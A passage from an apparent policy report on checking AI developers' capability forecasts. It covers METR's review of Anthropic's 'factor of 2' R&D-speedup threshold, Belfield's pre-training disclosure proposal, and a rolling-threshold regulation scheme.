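The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after that date. The invented developer's training run lasts 100 days, so an outside review on this timetable could score its forecast but couldn't help it decide whether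 to stop. An evaluator would need standing access and a short deadline at each checkpoint to help with that decision.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy on AI-driven acceleration uses a twofold speedup as its threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

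The private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

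METR has the stronger argument, although Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate and the company had a reason for leaning low. If the indicator was as uncertain as METR's later estimate from the capability index, which had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, an estimate of 1.97 would leave about a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. An estimate of 1.5 with the same relative error would leave about a 3.5% chance. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes both estimates, but 1.97 calls for preparation now and 1.5 probably doesn't.

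A developer whose result is near a limit should therefore report the number, its range and the chance that the true value is past the limit. If the invented developer had scored 49.5%, it could have accurately reported "within the warning limit" while being only a tenth of a point inside it. A developer should also decide before the run what to do if it can't tell which side of a limit it is on. If an uncertain result counts as below the limit, the developer has a reason to keep its measurements imprecise.

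The limit also needs a defined measure, or a company could choose whichever figure falls on the side of 2 that suits it. Anthropic's public statement was about the speed of research with AI's help, while its policy compares the pace of capability gains with an earlier pace. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the pace of capability gains through better methods alone requires methods to improve two to three times faster, because computing power also contributes to capabilities. If the researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the researchers have to work four to nine times faster, the square of the previous range. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times.

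In early November, Anthropic wrote in its public offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report, so her view rests on the public text.

Outsiders can also be wrong about the pace. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If an evaluator makes its own projection as a cross-check, that projection should be dated and scored like the developer's.

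### Telling the authorities before training

METR did its November reviews after the models already existed. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that companies share their expectations before a large training run begins. He builds on promises sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to assess risks before and during training and to tell governments what they couldn't safely tell the public.

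Belfield's list includes the model's expected capability level and whether it will approach a risk threshold. Companies would also share the planned dates, computation and data, how they will watch for surprises during the run, their security, and who will test the model and for how long. He thinks this would be little burden, because a company that keeps its promises will already have the information. If some details would help attackers or rivals, the company could publish a short statement and give the rest to its government.

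The regulator can also check the items against one another. Scaling laws connect computation, data and capability, so a company that planned to use a hundred times more computation but forecast hardly any gain would have to explain why. This check is weaker than it used to be, because better algorithms and RL now raise capability without a matching rise in computation. The regulator would also need the ladder results. Belfield asks only for an expected level of capability, which could be as broad as one of a company's safety tiers. That would help a government prepare, but it is too coarse to show that a checkpoint is 12 points ahead of its forecast.

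*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes requiring companies to register plans with a regulator, describing how they expect the model to behave and what would make them halt the run. On 1 January each year, the regulator would raise the maximum size for training runs. It would treat all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, so that nobody gained by rushing, and would keep some of its tests secret. Companies could also try to expose faults in their rivals' models. Models that behaved as expected and passed would go on sale on 31 December. If none passed, the regulator would delay the next increase in size.

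An advantage of the proposal is that a company able to predict its models well would get them approved more easily. But a model would also "behave as expected" if the company's forecast were vague enough to fit almost any result, so the regulator would have to score how specific the forecasts are. Commenters object that a company could get a much stronger model from better algorithms without exceeding the size limit, or use an unapproved model internally. One commenter expects the regulator to end up imposing an unlimited pause, since every model near superintelligence would look at least somewhat dangerous. By its own account, the proposal doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training, when a checkpoint test would be most useful.

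Belfield also listed the legal duties in force in January 2025, but the list is now out of date. President Trump revoked one of the main items, Executive Order 14110, that same month. The EU has since finalized its Code of Practice, and California and New York have their own laws on advanced AI. OpenAI's public account of how it meets the Californian and EU rules contains no capability forecasts, but the rules might still require them, because a company could file a forecast confidentially. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so providing a forecast requested under it would be a promise rather than a legal duty.

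To support the check, any of these rules would have to make the developer file a predicted score for a named test before training starts, then give the checkpoint scores to the same recipient. Requiring the developer to publish a safety policy, report finished test results, or estimate the year in which it will reach its next risk tier would not be enough.
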